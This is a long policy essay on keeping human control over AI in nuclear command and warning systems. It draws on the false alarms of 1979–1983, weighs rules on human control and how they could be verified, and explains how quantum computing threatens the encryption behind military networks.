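On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. So did screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces. The false warning came from the training tape that Lin thinks would also have fooled an AI. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's command plane, without him on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar crews, who had seen nothing, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

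On 3 June 1980, a computer chip costing less than a dollar failed in NORAD's communications equipment. The equipment constantly sent test messages that should have reported zero missiles, but the broken chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Displays at other command posts showed two missiles, then 200 or more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers saw that the numbers followed no pattern and differed between command posts, and that the sensors were detecting no attack. The fault returned three days later, and bomber crews started their engines again.

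The most famous case occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the warning centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he had been far from certain. He thought a real attack would involve many more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing.

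In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were working and the fault was in the equipment between them and the officers, while in 1983 the sensor itself was wrong. AI might have helped in 1980 by comparing the numbers with the raw radar data, and in 1983 by recognising sunlight on clouds. But in all three cases the officers needed another source of information that the fault had not affected. A program that merged all the sources into one answer before anyone saw them would have deprived the officers of it.

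Petrov also doubted the alarm because the number of missiles it reported made no sense to him as an attack. A screen that showed only "attack, high confidence" would have left out that number, which was the best reason to doubt the warning.

### What near misses can teach

The evidence on how well people judge false alarms is biased in their favour. If a false alarm had caused a nuclear war, probably nobody would have been left to study it. Governments also keep many incidents secret. Payne raises the same problem about the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which may look strong only because no past crisis put enough pressure on it.

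Even if we ignore this bias, counting false alarms can't rule out a high risk. A US Senate inquiry found that NORAD had around 150 false indications in 18 months of 1979 and 1980 that were serious enough for officers to consider whether an attack was under way. None led to war, but zero wars in 150 alarms is statistically compatible with a risk of up to 2 percent per alarm, which would be dangerously high. The true risk was probably much lower, because officers dismissed most of these alarms quickly, but we can't establish that from the count alone.

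The record also contains no real attack, so nobody knows whether people like Petrov would have recognised one. An officer who called every warning false would miss a real attack, but he would have been right every time so far, and the record could not distinguish him from a good officer.

People have also made fatal mistakes with the same kind of evidence outside nuclear warning. Three weeks before Petrov's decision, Soviet commanders mistook a Korean airliner for a spy plane and had a pilot shoot it down, killing 269 people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the plane was diving towards them, but the ship's computer had correctly recorded it as climbing, so trusting the computer would have saved lives.

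### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Petrov's doubts made statistical sense. To use invented numbers, suppose a real attack is under way in one of every million assessments, and a very good system detects 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 peaceful assessments.

In 100 million assessments, there would be 100 real attacks, and the system would detect nearly all of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 100 of the 10,100 alarms would be real, or 1 percent. In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* the share of attacks detected and *f* the rate of false alarms:

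chance that an alarm is real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *p*, which no sensor can measure. The table also shows how the result changes with a second sensor that performs as well as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

| Chance of an attack before the alarm | One sensor raises an alarm | Two sensors agree | The second sensor sees nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
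| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99.999% | 1% |

In a severe crisis, leaders might think an attack is a hundred times more likely than in ordinary times. They would then give an alarm from the same sensor a 50 percent chance of being real, instead of 1 percent. This reasoning is sound if they have judged the crisis correctly, but if they are wrong about their enemy's intentions, the alarm will seem to confirm their mistake. AI that exaggerated the enemy's hostility in an intelligence summary could have this effect without affecting the warning system.

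The 99 percent in the top row falls sharply if both sensors can make the same error, for example because a single program reads them. If one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms also occurs on the second, the figure falls to 50 percent. If one in ten does, it falls to 9 percent.

It would be hard to show that AI had made a single sensor good enough. For a peacetime alarm to be 90 percent likely to be real, the system could give only one false alarm in about nine million assessments. To show this with reasonable confidence, its developers would have to run it for some 27 million peacetime assessments without a false alarm, which would take about 3,000 years at one an hour. They could test it faster on simulated data, but the result would then depend on how realistic the simulation was.

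### Which claims hold up?

The evidence supports the claim that today's language models are unfit to give unsupervised advice in a nuclear crisis. Their answers change between runs and with small differences in wording, and nobody has a record of real nuclear decisions to test them against. The high rates of nuclear use came from games that rewarded escalation, and the same model could look cautious or reckless depending on the task, so the evidence does not support the stronger claim that AI is inherently prone to escalate.

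As supporters of military AI point out, people make terrible mistakes too, and better software could prevent some false alarms. Elbaum and Panter also show that simple instructions can reduce escalation, at least in one small model. But even with a much more accurate system, most peacetime alarms would be false, so officers would still need independent evidence and time to check them.

Payne cites a survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) as evidence that automation may make nuclear threats more believable. This supports one premise of the American "dead hand" proposal for automated retaliation, but the false alarms are strong evidence against the proposal itself. In 1979, a machine that acted on what the screens showed could have launched without the six-minute wait.

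The case for human control is therefore stronger than the case for human judgement in general. People stopped the known false alarms when they had something to check the warning against and a few minutes to do it. There is much less evidence that a president would do as well with a single recommendation and no way to check it. Guterres's claim that new technology compounds the nuclear threat is plausible where AI supplies that kind of recommendation, but nobody has shown how much AI raises the risk, or that every use of it does.

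## Could a rule on human control be defined and verified?

Negotiators could write a usable rule today if they listed the actions that people must perform instead of arguing over the phrase "human control". Checking whether a government followed the rule would be much harder.

"Human control" can describe very different arrangements. The Arms Control Association distinguishes a person "in the loop", whose approval the system needs, from a person "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. If a missile force fired after three minutes unless the president cancelled the launch, the president would be on the loop, and a government could call that human control.

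Recent diplomacy has not clarified this. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which was only about nuclear use, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

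A list of permitted and forbidden actions would avoid this ambiguity, and would also answer Russia's complaint that the terms are undefined.

### Three possible rules

Here are three such rules, each of which includes the ones before it:

- **Launch rule:** an authorised person must order any nuclear launch.
- **Warning rule:** people must also judge whether an attack is real, using information that no AI has interpreted for them.
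- **Exclusion rule:** governments must also keep AI out of specified NC3 functions.

The exclusion rule has to name functions because "no AI in NC3" would mean different things in different countries. SIPRI reports that in China NC3 refers mainly to software for command and control, while the American definition ranges from situational awareness and planning to managing the forces. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) distinguishes three functions that the rule could name: warning of an attack, supporting the decision, and adaptive targeting, which means choosing or changing targets as a conflict develops.

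The exclusion rule would also be dangerous without the launch rule, because a fully automatic Perimeter would have needed no AI.

### One crisis under all three

Suppose a country's infrared satellites detect bright heat sources in a rival's missile fields at a time of high tension. Two minutes later, an AI system reports 12 missiles heading for the country's silos, with 96 percent confidence and 28 minutes until impact. It recommends firing 50 missiles at the rival's bases before minute 20. Ground radars cannot confirm the attack until about minute 12. The alarm is false. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds, and the AI's confidence was higher because the two countries were already close to war.

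Under the launch rule, the president could read the report at minute 6, approve the recommendation at minute 8 and start a nuclear war before the radars had anything to show. The rule forbids only a launch that nobody orders. Even this needs careful drafting, because a government could exploit three gaps:

1. It could treat the president's silence as consent.
2. The president could approve launches in advance, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed for their American "dead hand".
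3. One approval could cover many later decisions.

Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, describes the third possibility in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. A president might approve "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find and attack their own targets. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects AI to make many decisions after that, possibly including further nuclear use. A tighter launch rule would therefore require a person to order each launch after receiving the warning that prompted it. It would still have to let leaders delegate to other people, as British prime ministers do in sealed letters to submarine captains.

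Under the warning rule, the AI could still alert the crews, but they would examine the satellite images and radar data without seeing the 96 percent. At minute 12, the radar crew would find no missiles. At about minute 13, the president would hear that people had not confirmed an attack, leaving seven minutes before the recommended deadline. The AI could then offer options, and the president could still ignore the crews and launch.

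This is probably the rule that would help most in a false alarm, but if the attack were real and came from a nearby submarine, the incoming missiles might land before the crews finished. A government that planned to launch its silo-based missiles on warning would have to accept losing them. The leaders of Pugwash sensibly combine their call for human control with one for longer decision times.

The warning rule is also hard to define, because modern sensors cannot produce an image without software, and some American early-warning sensors reportedly already use simple forms of AI. Negotiators would have to distinguish software that cleans up a signal from software that interprets it. They could require that the crew receive at least one source of information that software has not interpreted.

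Under an exclusion rule covering all three functions, the AI report and the recommendation would not exist. The president would choose from options that people had prepared. But the false alarm might still happen, since the Soviet satellite system made the same mistake in 1983 without modern AI. The crew would also not have a program trained to recognise sunlight on clouds. McGuire says "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to greatly improve detection.

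Kimball's narrower exclusion would allow AI in early warning if it is physically disconnected from launch authority, but would keep it out of target selection. A disconnected system could therefore legally report the 12 missiles but not recommend firing at the rival's bases.

| Action in the crisis | Launch rule | Warning rule | Exclusion of all three functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alerts crews to a possible attack | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
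| Crews pass on the AI's judgement without their own | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI recommends a response | Allowed | Allowed after people judge the warning | Forbidden |
| AI chooses targets within an approved option | Allowed unless the rule covers each launch | Same | Forbidden |
| AI launches because the president does not answer | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI predicts when a radar will need repair | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

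### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Kimball's proposed freeze on strategic launchers shows how much easier it is to count large objects. He puts Russia and the United States at fewer than 800 launchers each, China at about 550 including empty silos, and France and Britain at about 96 together. Governments would therefore have to track fewer than 2,250 silos, mobile launchers, submarine tubes and bombers, and could do much of this by satellite. New START inspectors could also count a missile's covered warheads without seeing their design.

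Some physical parts of a nuclear programme are hard to monitor, and software is even harder. Open Nuclear Network, which studies nuclear programmes from open sources, found that outsiders can observe North Korea's reactors and known enrichment sites much better than its warhead production and storage.

**Software is easy to copy and change.** Inspectors could record a program's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and check it again on their next visit. But they would not know what the warning centre had run between visits, or whether another program was running on a computer they had not seen. Replacing a program can take minutes, whereas building a hidden missile force takes years. A small violation also matters more, because one undeclared connection could allow an automatic launch, while ten undeclared missiles would barely change the balance between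 two large arsenals.

**The systems are secret, and their owners may not fully understand them.** Vaddi says that how each country integrates AI into its military is "obviously a well-kept secret". The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) describes a US shift from old analogue equipment to digital systems, with several organisations responsible for buying them. A government making this change might struggle to give inspectors a complete list of its systems even if it wanted to.

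**An inspection could expose weaknesses.** A rival's inspectors would see details that could help an enemy fool a warning program. Software has no simple equivalent of the covers over the warheads. Cryptographers can in principle prove that a program has some property without revealing the program, but the inspectors would still need to know that the same program was connected to the real missiles.

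Kimball's physical separation might be the easiest requirement to inspect, because inspectors can look for cables. But they would have to find every connection, and an officer could still pass on the AI's conclusion by telephone. The launch and warning rules are even harder to verify, because they concern what people do in a crisis. Inspectors could watch crews check everything properly in an exercise, but that would not show what the crews would do in a war.

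### What partial measures could reveal

Governments could adopt several less ambitious measures without opening their command centres to inspectors.

| Measure | What other states would learn | How a state could evade it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public doctrine | What the government says people must do | Interpret it loosely, or issue a secret order that contradicts it |
| Legislation | What officials may legally build, and sometimes what they spend | Write classified exceptions, or repeal the law |
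| Exchanged descriptions of safeguards | Which functions use AI and where people check it | Leave out a system or describe it vaguely |
| National fail-safe review | That a review took place, and perhaps its general findings | Limit what reviewers can see, or ignore them |
| Shared testing standards | Which errors and failures a state tests for | Test one version and install another |
| Crisis hotline | How the other side explains an event | Lie, or leave the call unanswered |
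| Incident notification | Accidents that the other side chooses to report | Define "incident" narrowly, or stay silent |

A public doctrine can spread between countries even if nobody verifies compliance. McGuire recalls suggesting in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department officials found the idea strange, and he thinks a sentence doing so got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". Britain and France adopted versions of it, and American officials then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China. Vaddi considers the resulting sentence a success but would not call it an agreement.

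A state may also change its doctrine once the reasons for it no longer apply. SIPRI quotes the commander of Russia's missile forces as saying in December 2024 that replacing a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". His reason was that the military had not fully studied the technology, and a better program would remove that objection.

**Legislation** is harder for officials to ignore than a policy statement, but the law Congress passed in 2024 only states a policy. A spending ban, like the one in the failed 2023 bill, would be stronger because auditors could look for violations and officials who approved them could face consequences. Foreign governments would learn something from the public parts of budgets and hearings, but much less from a similar law in China or Russia, where the legislature does not independently supervise the armed forces.

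For **exchanged descriptions**, SIPRI suggests that nuclear-armed states first identify the features of AI they find destabilising, then discuss how the risks differ between command functions. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds independent audits to the regular reports he had already proposed. Audits could make the descriptions more credible, but they would face the same secrecy problem as inspections. Without audits, a report might contain almost nothing. When a member of the British parliament asked about AI in NC3 in 2025, the Ministry of Defence replied that research to "identify, understand, and mitigate" the risks was under way. In a useful report, a state would at least disclose whether crews see the AI's conclusion before reaching their own.

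**Fail-safe reviews**, unlike the other measures, can make a country safer even if its rivals don't conduct them. In such a review, experts look for ways that accident, error or interference could cause a country's own nuclear weapons to go off or give its leaders a false warning. The United States conducted one in 2022, and SIPRI wants future reviews to cover AI failures and attacks on information systems. Other countries would learn little from these reviews, but fixing the faults would also make rivals safer, because they are the likely victims of a mistaken launch.

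**Shared testing standards** could help for the same reason. In the invented crisis, a good test would have shown what the AI did when a satellite detected sunlight on clouds, or when political tension raised the AI's confidence without new sensor data. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was talking about models that companies release, not nuclear warning systems. Extending the exchange to nuclear systems would be awkward, because a test that helped China reduce false alarms might also help it improve its missile tracking.

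SIPRI also suggests adapting the shutdown mechanisms that AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A crew that could switch off its warning software would have more control, but only if it still practised working without the software.

Diplomats have made the most progress on **hotlines and incident notification**. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Bessent later described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. The governments have not publicly settled whether a fault in a nuclear warning system would count as one.

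In the invented crisis, the president could call the rival and ask whether it had launched. A denial would prove little by itself, because an attacker would deny it too. But it would support the radar crew's report, and the rival might explain an unusual event that the AI had misread. SIPRI thinks dedicated AI hotlines could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan, where missile flights are short. The short flights also mean the two sides would have to answer very quickly.

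Another approach is to regulate what machines visibly do. SIPRI takes the idea from the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on avoiding incidents at sea and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. Governments could, for example, agree on how uncrewed vessels should behave near the other side's nuclear-armed submarines. They might then be able to detect a violation without inspecting the software, although undersea encounters are hard to observe. Such rules would not cover a warning program inside a bunker.

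### Can an unverifiable rule work?

The history of biological weapons supports the view that a rule without verification can be useless. The 1972 convention banning them had no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. A former deputy head of its civilian branch later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, which the convention gave them no way to check.

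The nuclear reductions of 1991 support the opposite view. George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar promises. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Washington has since accused Russia of not fully keeping its promises, and nobody can settle that dispute from public evidence. Even so, the two countries removed thousands of warheads from service, leaving far fewer tactical weapons deployed.

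The difference probably came from what each government wanted. Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons and thought they could hide them. In 1991, Moscow worried about losing control of warheads scattered across a collapsing country, and Washington no longer had much use for many of its own. Governments seem more likely to keep unverified promises when they have their own reasons to do so.

By this standard, the launch rule should hold up fairly well. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because political leaders would never hand over the most important decision of their lives. The rule would face a harder test if a government began to fear, as the Soviet Union did, that an attack could kill its leaders before they could respond.

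Domestic law could help in that case. Secretly automating a launch would require engineers, officers and lawyers, and a law against it would give any of them grounds to refuse or to inform a legislator. Foreign governments would have good reason to trust this safeguard more in some countries than in others.

The warning rule would be more tempting to break, since a government might want a faster answer than its crews could give. But breaking it would not give that government the kind of advantage that a hidden stockpile of weapons would. If a rival let AI judge its warnings, a mistaken attack would become more likely, which is a good reason to object but not to do the same. The rival's missiles would not arrive any sooner, and another country's radar crews would be no less useful. A country can therefore gain from keeping its own crews independent even if it suspects that everyone else has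 stopped.

This reasoning does not apply to a ban on AI in nuclear targeting. A program that could find mobile missile launchers might let a country destroy much of its rival's arsenal in a first strike, so a government that obeyed the ban would have a lot to lose if the other side cheated. The targeting ban would restrain nuclear forces more than any other part of Kimball's proposal, and it is also the part governments would most want to verify.

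## What quantum computing could change for nuclear weapons

A quantum computer calculates with qubits, which can hold a mixture of 0 and 1. Guterres told the NPT conference that quantum computing adds to the nuclear threat but did not say how, and none of the conference's drafts seems to have mentioned it. The best-supported worry is that a large quantum computer could break codes that protect military networks. It might also help states design weapons or plan strikes, though there is little evidence for this. Quantum sensors, which governments often group with quantum computers, might help find the submarines that nuclear powers rely on for retaliation.

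### Breaking a code by finding a period

Many civilian and military networks use public-key cryptography, in which each user has a private key and a matching public key that anyone can see. Two strangers can use it to agree on a secret key for an encrypted conversation. A sender can also sign a message with their private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

In RSA, one of the most common systems, the public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. With ordinary computers, the best attack on 2048-bit RSA would take about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

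In 1994 Peter Shor, an American mathematician, showed that a quantum computer could find the primes much faster by looking for a repeating pattern. For the number 15, the method works like this:

1. Pick a number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Raise 7 to successive powers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7, 4, 13, 1 again. The pattern repeats every four steps, so its period is 4.
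3. Because 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 15 must divide 7⁴ − 1 exactly. This equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50.
4. 15 divides neither 48 nor 50 alone, so each must contain one of its factors. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5.

Some starting numbers fail. With 14 the period is 2, but 14 + 1 is already a multiple of 15, so the last step gives no useful factor and the attacker has to pick another number.

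Only the search for the period needs a quantum computer. For a 2048-bit number, the period can be hundreds of digits long, so an ordinary computer cannot find it by calculating powers until they repeat. A quantum computer puts qubits into a combination of all the exponents and calculates the remainders for all of them together. Reading the qubits at this point would give only one random exponent, so the machine first performs a quantum Fourier transform, which cancels out most of the possible readings and leaves those that fit the period.

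If the machine uses eight qubits, which have 256 possible values, to factor 15, and the period is 4, the reading can only be 0, 64, 128 or 192. Readings of 64 and 192 are one quarter and three quarters of 256, so either one reveals the period. After a reading of 0 or 128, the attacker has to run the machine again.

Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem, finding how many times a point on a curve was added to itself. A version of Shor's algorithm solves that too. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) explains that the number of steps in the best attacks with ordinary computers is roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, or about 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit curve. Elliptic-curve keys are nearly ten times shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller quantum computer could break them.

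An enemy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it has a large enough quantum computer. It cannot forge digital signatures until it has that computer, but forgery could do more damage because it would let the enemy impersonate people or install its own software.

### Why shared keys are safer

*The quantum algorithm that could crack the world* (Ball, 2026) describes Shor's algorithm as a possible threat to almost all digital security. One large exception is symmetric encryption, in which the sender and receiver already share a secret key, so there is no public key from which an attacker could calculate it.

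Grover's algorithm, the main quantum attack on symmetric ciphers, can search all possible keys in roughly the square root of that number of steps. For AES-128, a standard cipher with 128-bit keys, it would still have to run the cipher about 2⁶⁴ times in a row. At an optimistic one microsecond per run, that would take about 585,000 years. A million quantum computers working together would be only a thousand times faster and would need about 585 years. A 256-bit key would require about 2¹²⁸ runs.

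The difficulty with symmetric encryption is getting the same key to both ends safely. Armed forces can send keys in advance by courier, but a web browser cannot do that with every site it visits, so it uses public-key cryptography to agree on a key.

### What protects nuclear orders?

The Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy*, released in June 2026, officially links quantum computers to nuclear weapons. It lists "the authorization and deployment of nuclear weapons" among the activities for which insecure communications are an existential threat. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, a research group that studies nuclear command, thinks quantum technology could be one of the most powerful new influences on it. *Nuclear security at risk*, from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warns that quantum computing "could spell disaster" for the networks that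 protect nuclear command.

The Pentagon's strategy does not identify the ciphers that protect NC3, so outsiders have to infer what a quantum computer could break. There are several clues:

- The most sensitive equipment needs certification by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency, and gets its keys from the NSA's own distribution system. The strategy accepts keys delivered in advance through that system but rejects them for less sensitive equipment. The main nuclear links therefore probably use symmetric encryption.
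- The NSA plans to adapt the distribution system to post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods designed to withstand a large quantum computer. This suggests that public-key methods still play some part in how keys reach the equipment.
- A quantum computer cannot calculate the random codes that the president and the launch crews already hold.
- Submarines receive messages over very slow radio links. The US government says one of the new post-quantum signatures takes up 1 to 2 kilobytes. At an assumed 200 bits a second, a 2-kilobyte signature would take 80 seconds to send. A short symmetric code is much more practical.

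Forging a launch order with a quantum computer therefore looks very unlikely, at least in the United States. An attack on software would be more realistic. Manufacturers digitally sign their updates so that equipment can reject fakes, and the Pentagon warns that forged signatures could allow an enemy to install malware in weapon systems. The enemy would use a quantum computer to work out the manufacturer's private key from its public key, then sign a malicious update. It would still have to deliver the update, perhaps through a supplier or a corrupt technician, to equipment that may not be connected to an outside network.

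Such malware would be more likely to corrupt a warning or block an order than to launch a missile, since crews still have to check the codes and act together. But this could also be dangerous, because a government that found forged software in one warning computer might stop trusting the others, including those that correctly reported no attack.

Many ordinary military networks feed into nuclear command, as Shanahan pointed out, and these less protected networks are probably the easiest targets. An enemy that decrypted their old traffic might learn how a warning radar performs, where submarines have patrolled or how officers behave in exercises. Suppose it recorded an encrypted plan in 2026 that had to stay secret for ten years, and built a code-breaking machine in 2033. It could read the plan three years before the secrecy period ended, even if the plan's owner had replaced all its encryption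 in 2027.

### How large a machine would it take?

Physical qubits make too many errors for long calculations. Engineers therefore combine many of them into one logical qubit, in which they can find and correct errors. Estimates of the computing resources needed to break encryption depend heavily on how many physical qubits each logical qubit needs.

Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer in eight hours would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025) reduced this to under a million, though the calculation would take up to a week. Both estimates assume qubits that connect only to their neighbours on a grid and fail once in 1,000 operations.

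Most of the reduction came from better methods, including new arithmetic. The 2019 design held complete 2048-bit numbers in its qubits. Gidney's design breaks the calculation into remainders after division by many small primes and adds up only the leading digits of the result. An approximate answer is enough because the attacker needs the pattern, not the exact remainders. Chevignard and colleagues found this approach in 2024, but their version needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive type of logical operation. Gidney cut that number by a factor of more than 100 and also stored idle logical qubits in fewer physical qubits.

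In March 2026, researchers at Google and elsewhere estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). One version of the attack uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates, and would take about 18 minutes at 15 microseconds per gate. An attacker could do half of the work before seeing the target's public key, and the rest would take about 9 minutes.

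Babbush and colleagues kept the design of the attack secret and published a cryptographic proof that they had it. By June, Schrottenloher (2026) had published a similar design in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. It uses about 1.5 percent more qubits than theirs and at least 6.5 percent fewer Toffoli gates.

Other 2026 estimates are for different kinds of hardware. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) is an October estimate for cat qubits, which the French company Alice & Bob is developing and which naturally suppress one of the two main kinds of error. It cites the trapped-ion estimate in the table.

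| Estimate | Code | Hardware | Physical qubits | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting grid | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| "Pinnacle" design, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting, with many long-distance connections | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
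| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting grid | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes, or 9–12 after preparation |
| Trapped ions, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Trapped ions | 20,000 | 26 days |

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives an even lower minimum. One of its designs needs about 19,000 to 26,000 qubits to break elliptic-curve cryptography and 67,000 to 102,000 to break RSA-2048, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel.

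The table makes progress look faster than it is, because the lowest figures assume hardware that nobody has built at this scale. Babbush and colleagues note that the Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others and uses error-correcting codes that nobody has simulated extensively. They consider half a million simpler qubits the better understood route. *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic, 2026) objects that even Gidney's estimate assumes a chip with no defective qubits. The fairest comparison is between Gidney's two estimates, which show a twentyfold reduction in six years under the same hardware assumptions.

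If an enemy wanted to break into a conversation during a crisis, it would matter whether the attack took minutes or weeks. A machine that took weeks would be enough to decrypt messages recorded years ago, or to break a signing key that a manufacturer has used for a decade.

### How close are the machines?

The best machines of late 2026 are still far too small. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that one used 70 error-corrected logical qubits for a task that would take ordinary supercomputers years. Babbush and colleagues' smallest design needs 1,200 logical qubits, about 17 times as many.

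The gap in reliability may be larger. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in November the company Quantinuum reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 percent on its Helios machine. If each step failed at that rate, an attack with 70 million steps would still have about 350 failures.

Counts of logical qubits can also mislead. The company Infleqtion ran 30 of them on 80 atoms, but with a code that could detect errors and not correct them (Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). When such a code detects an error in a short calculation, the user can discard the result and start again. This would not work for Shor's algorithm, because almost every run would contain an error.

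Despite these gaps, the danger may be less than decades away. The machines are improving while the estimates fall, and Babbush and colleagues note that AI has sped up the search for better error-correcting codes. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a June 2026 memo to US government agencies, Vought (2026) said that no code-breaking quantum computer was known to exist but that one might appear "in the coming decade".

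The US government has set these deadlines for replacing vulnerable cryptography:

| Systems | What they must do | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most important civilian systems | Agree on keys by post-quantum methods | End of 2030 |
| Most important civilian systems | Use post-quantum signatures | 2031 |
| Remaining civilian systems | Complete the change | 2035 |
| All Pentagon systems | Support post-quantum cryptography or leave service | End of 2030 |
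| All Pentagon systems | Use post-quantum cryptography | End of 2031 |

The civilian deadline for agreeing on keys comes first, which makes sense because enemies can already record messages to decrypt later. The Pentagon allows exceptions to its deadlines, and says in its strategy that changing complicated weapon systems will probably be slow and expensive. Rushing the change could also be dangerous, because a fault in new encryption might block a genuine order. The Pentagon does not accept quantum key distribution, which sends keys as quantum signals, as a substitute for post-quantum cryptography.

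AI may threaten some encryption before quantum computers do. In September 2026, AI agents helped raise the record for factoring an RSA number on ordinary computers to 896 bits. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster transition (Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

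Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards (Alspach (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*). Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller (2026)) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to move quickly. Whether the weaknesses affect NC3 is not publicly known.

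### Weapons design and targeting

A quantum computer could be good at simulating molecules and materials, because the quantum behavior of their electrons quickly becomes too complex for an ordinary computer as the number of electrons grows. Weapons scientists might use these simulations to study the chemistry of explosives or how plutonium ages. A state that refrains from nuclear testing might then have more confidence in its old warheads, or in new designs.

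The evidence that quantum computing could change nuclear weapons is weak. SIPRI's *Military and security dimensions of quantum technologies* (2025) found no conclusive case of a quantum computer beating ordinary ones on a useful problem, though experts thought one might come within one to three years. Ordinary supercomputers already simulate the shock waves, heat and radiation that make up much of the physics of a nuclear explosion. Designers can check those simulations against old test results, and they would still need such data if they used a quantum computer.

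Quantum computers might find better ways to assign warheads to targets, but planners can already make these assignments with ordinary computers and have months to prepare a plan. The calculation also matters less than the information that goes into it, because even a perfect plan for attacking mobile missiles is useless if planners do not know where the missiles are.

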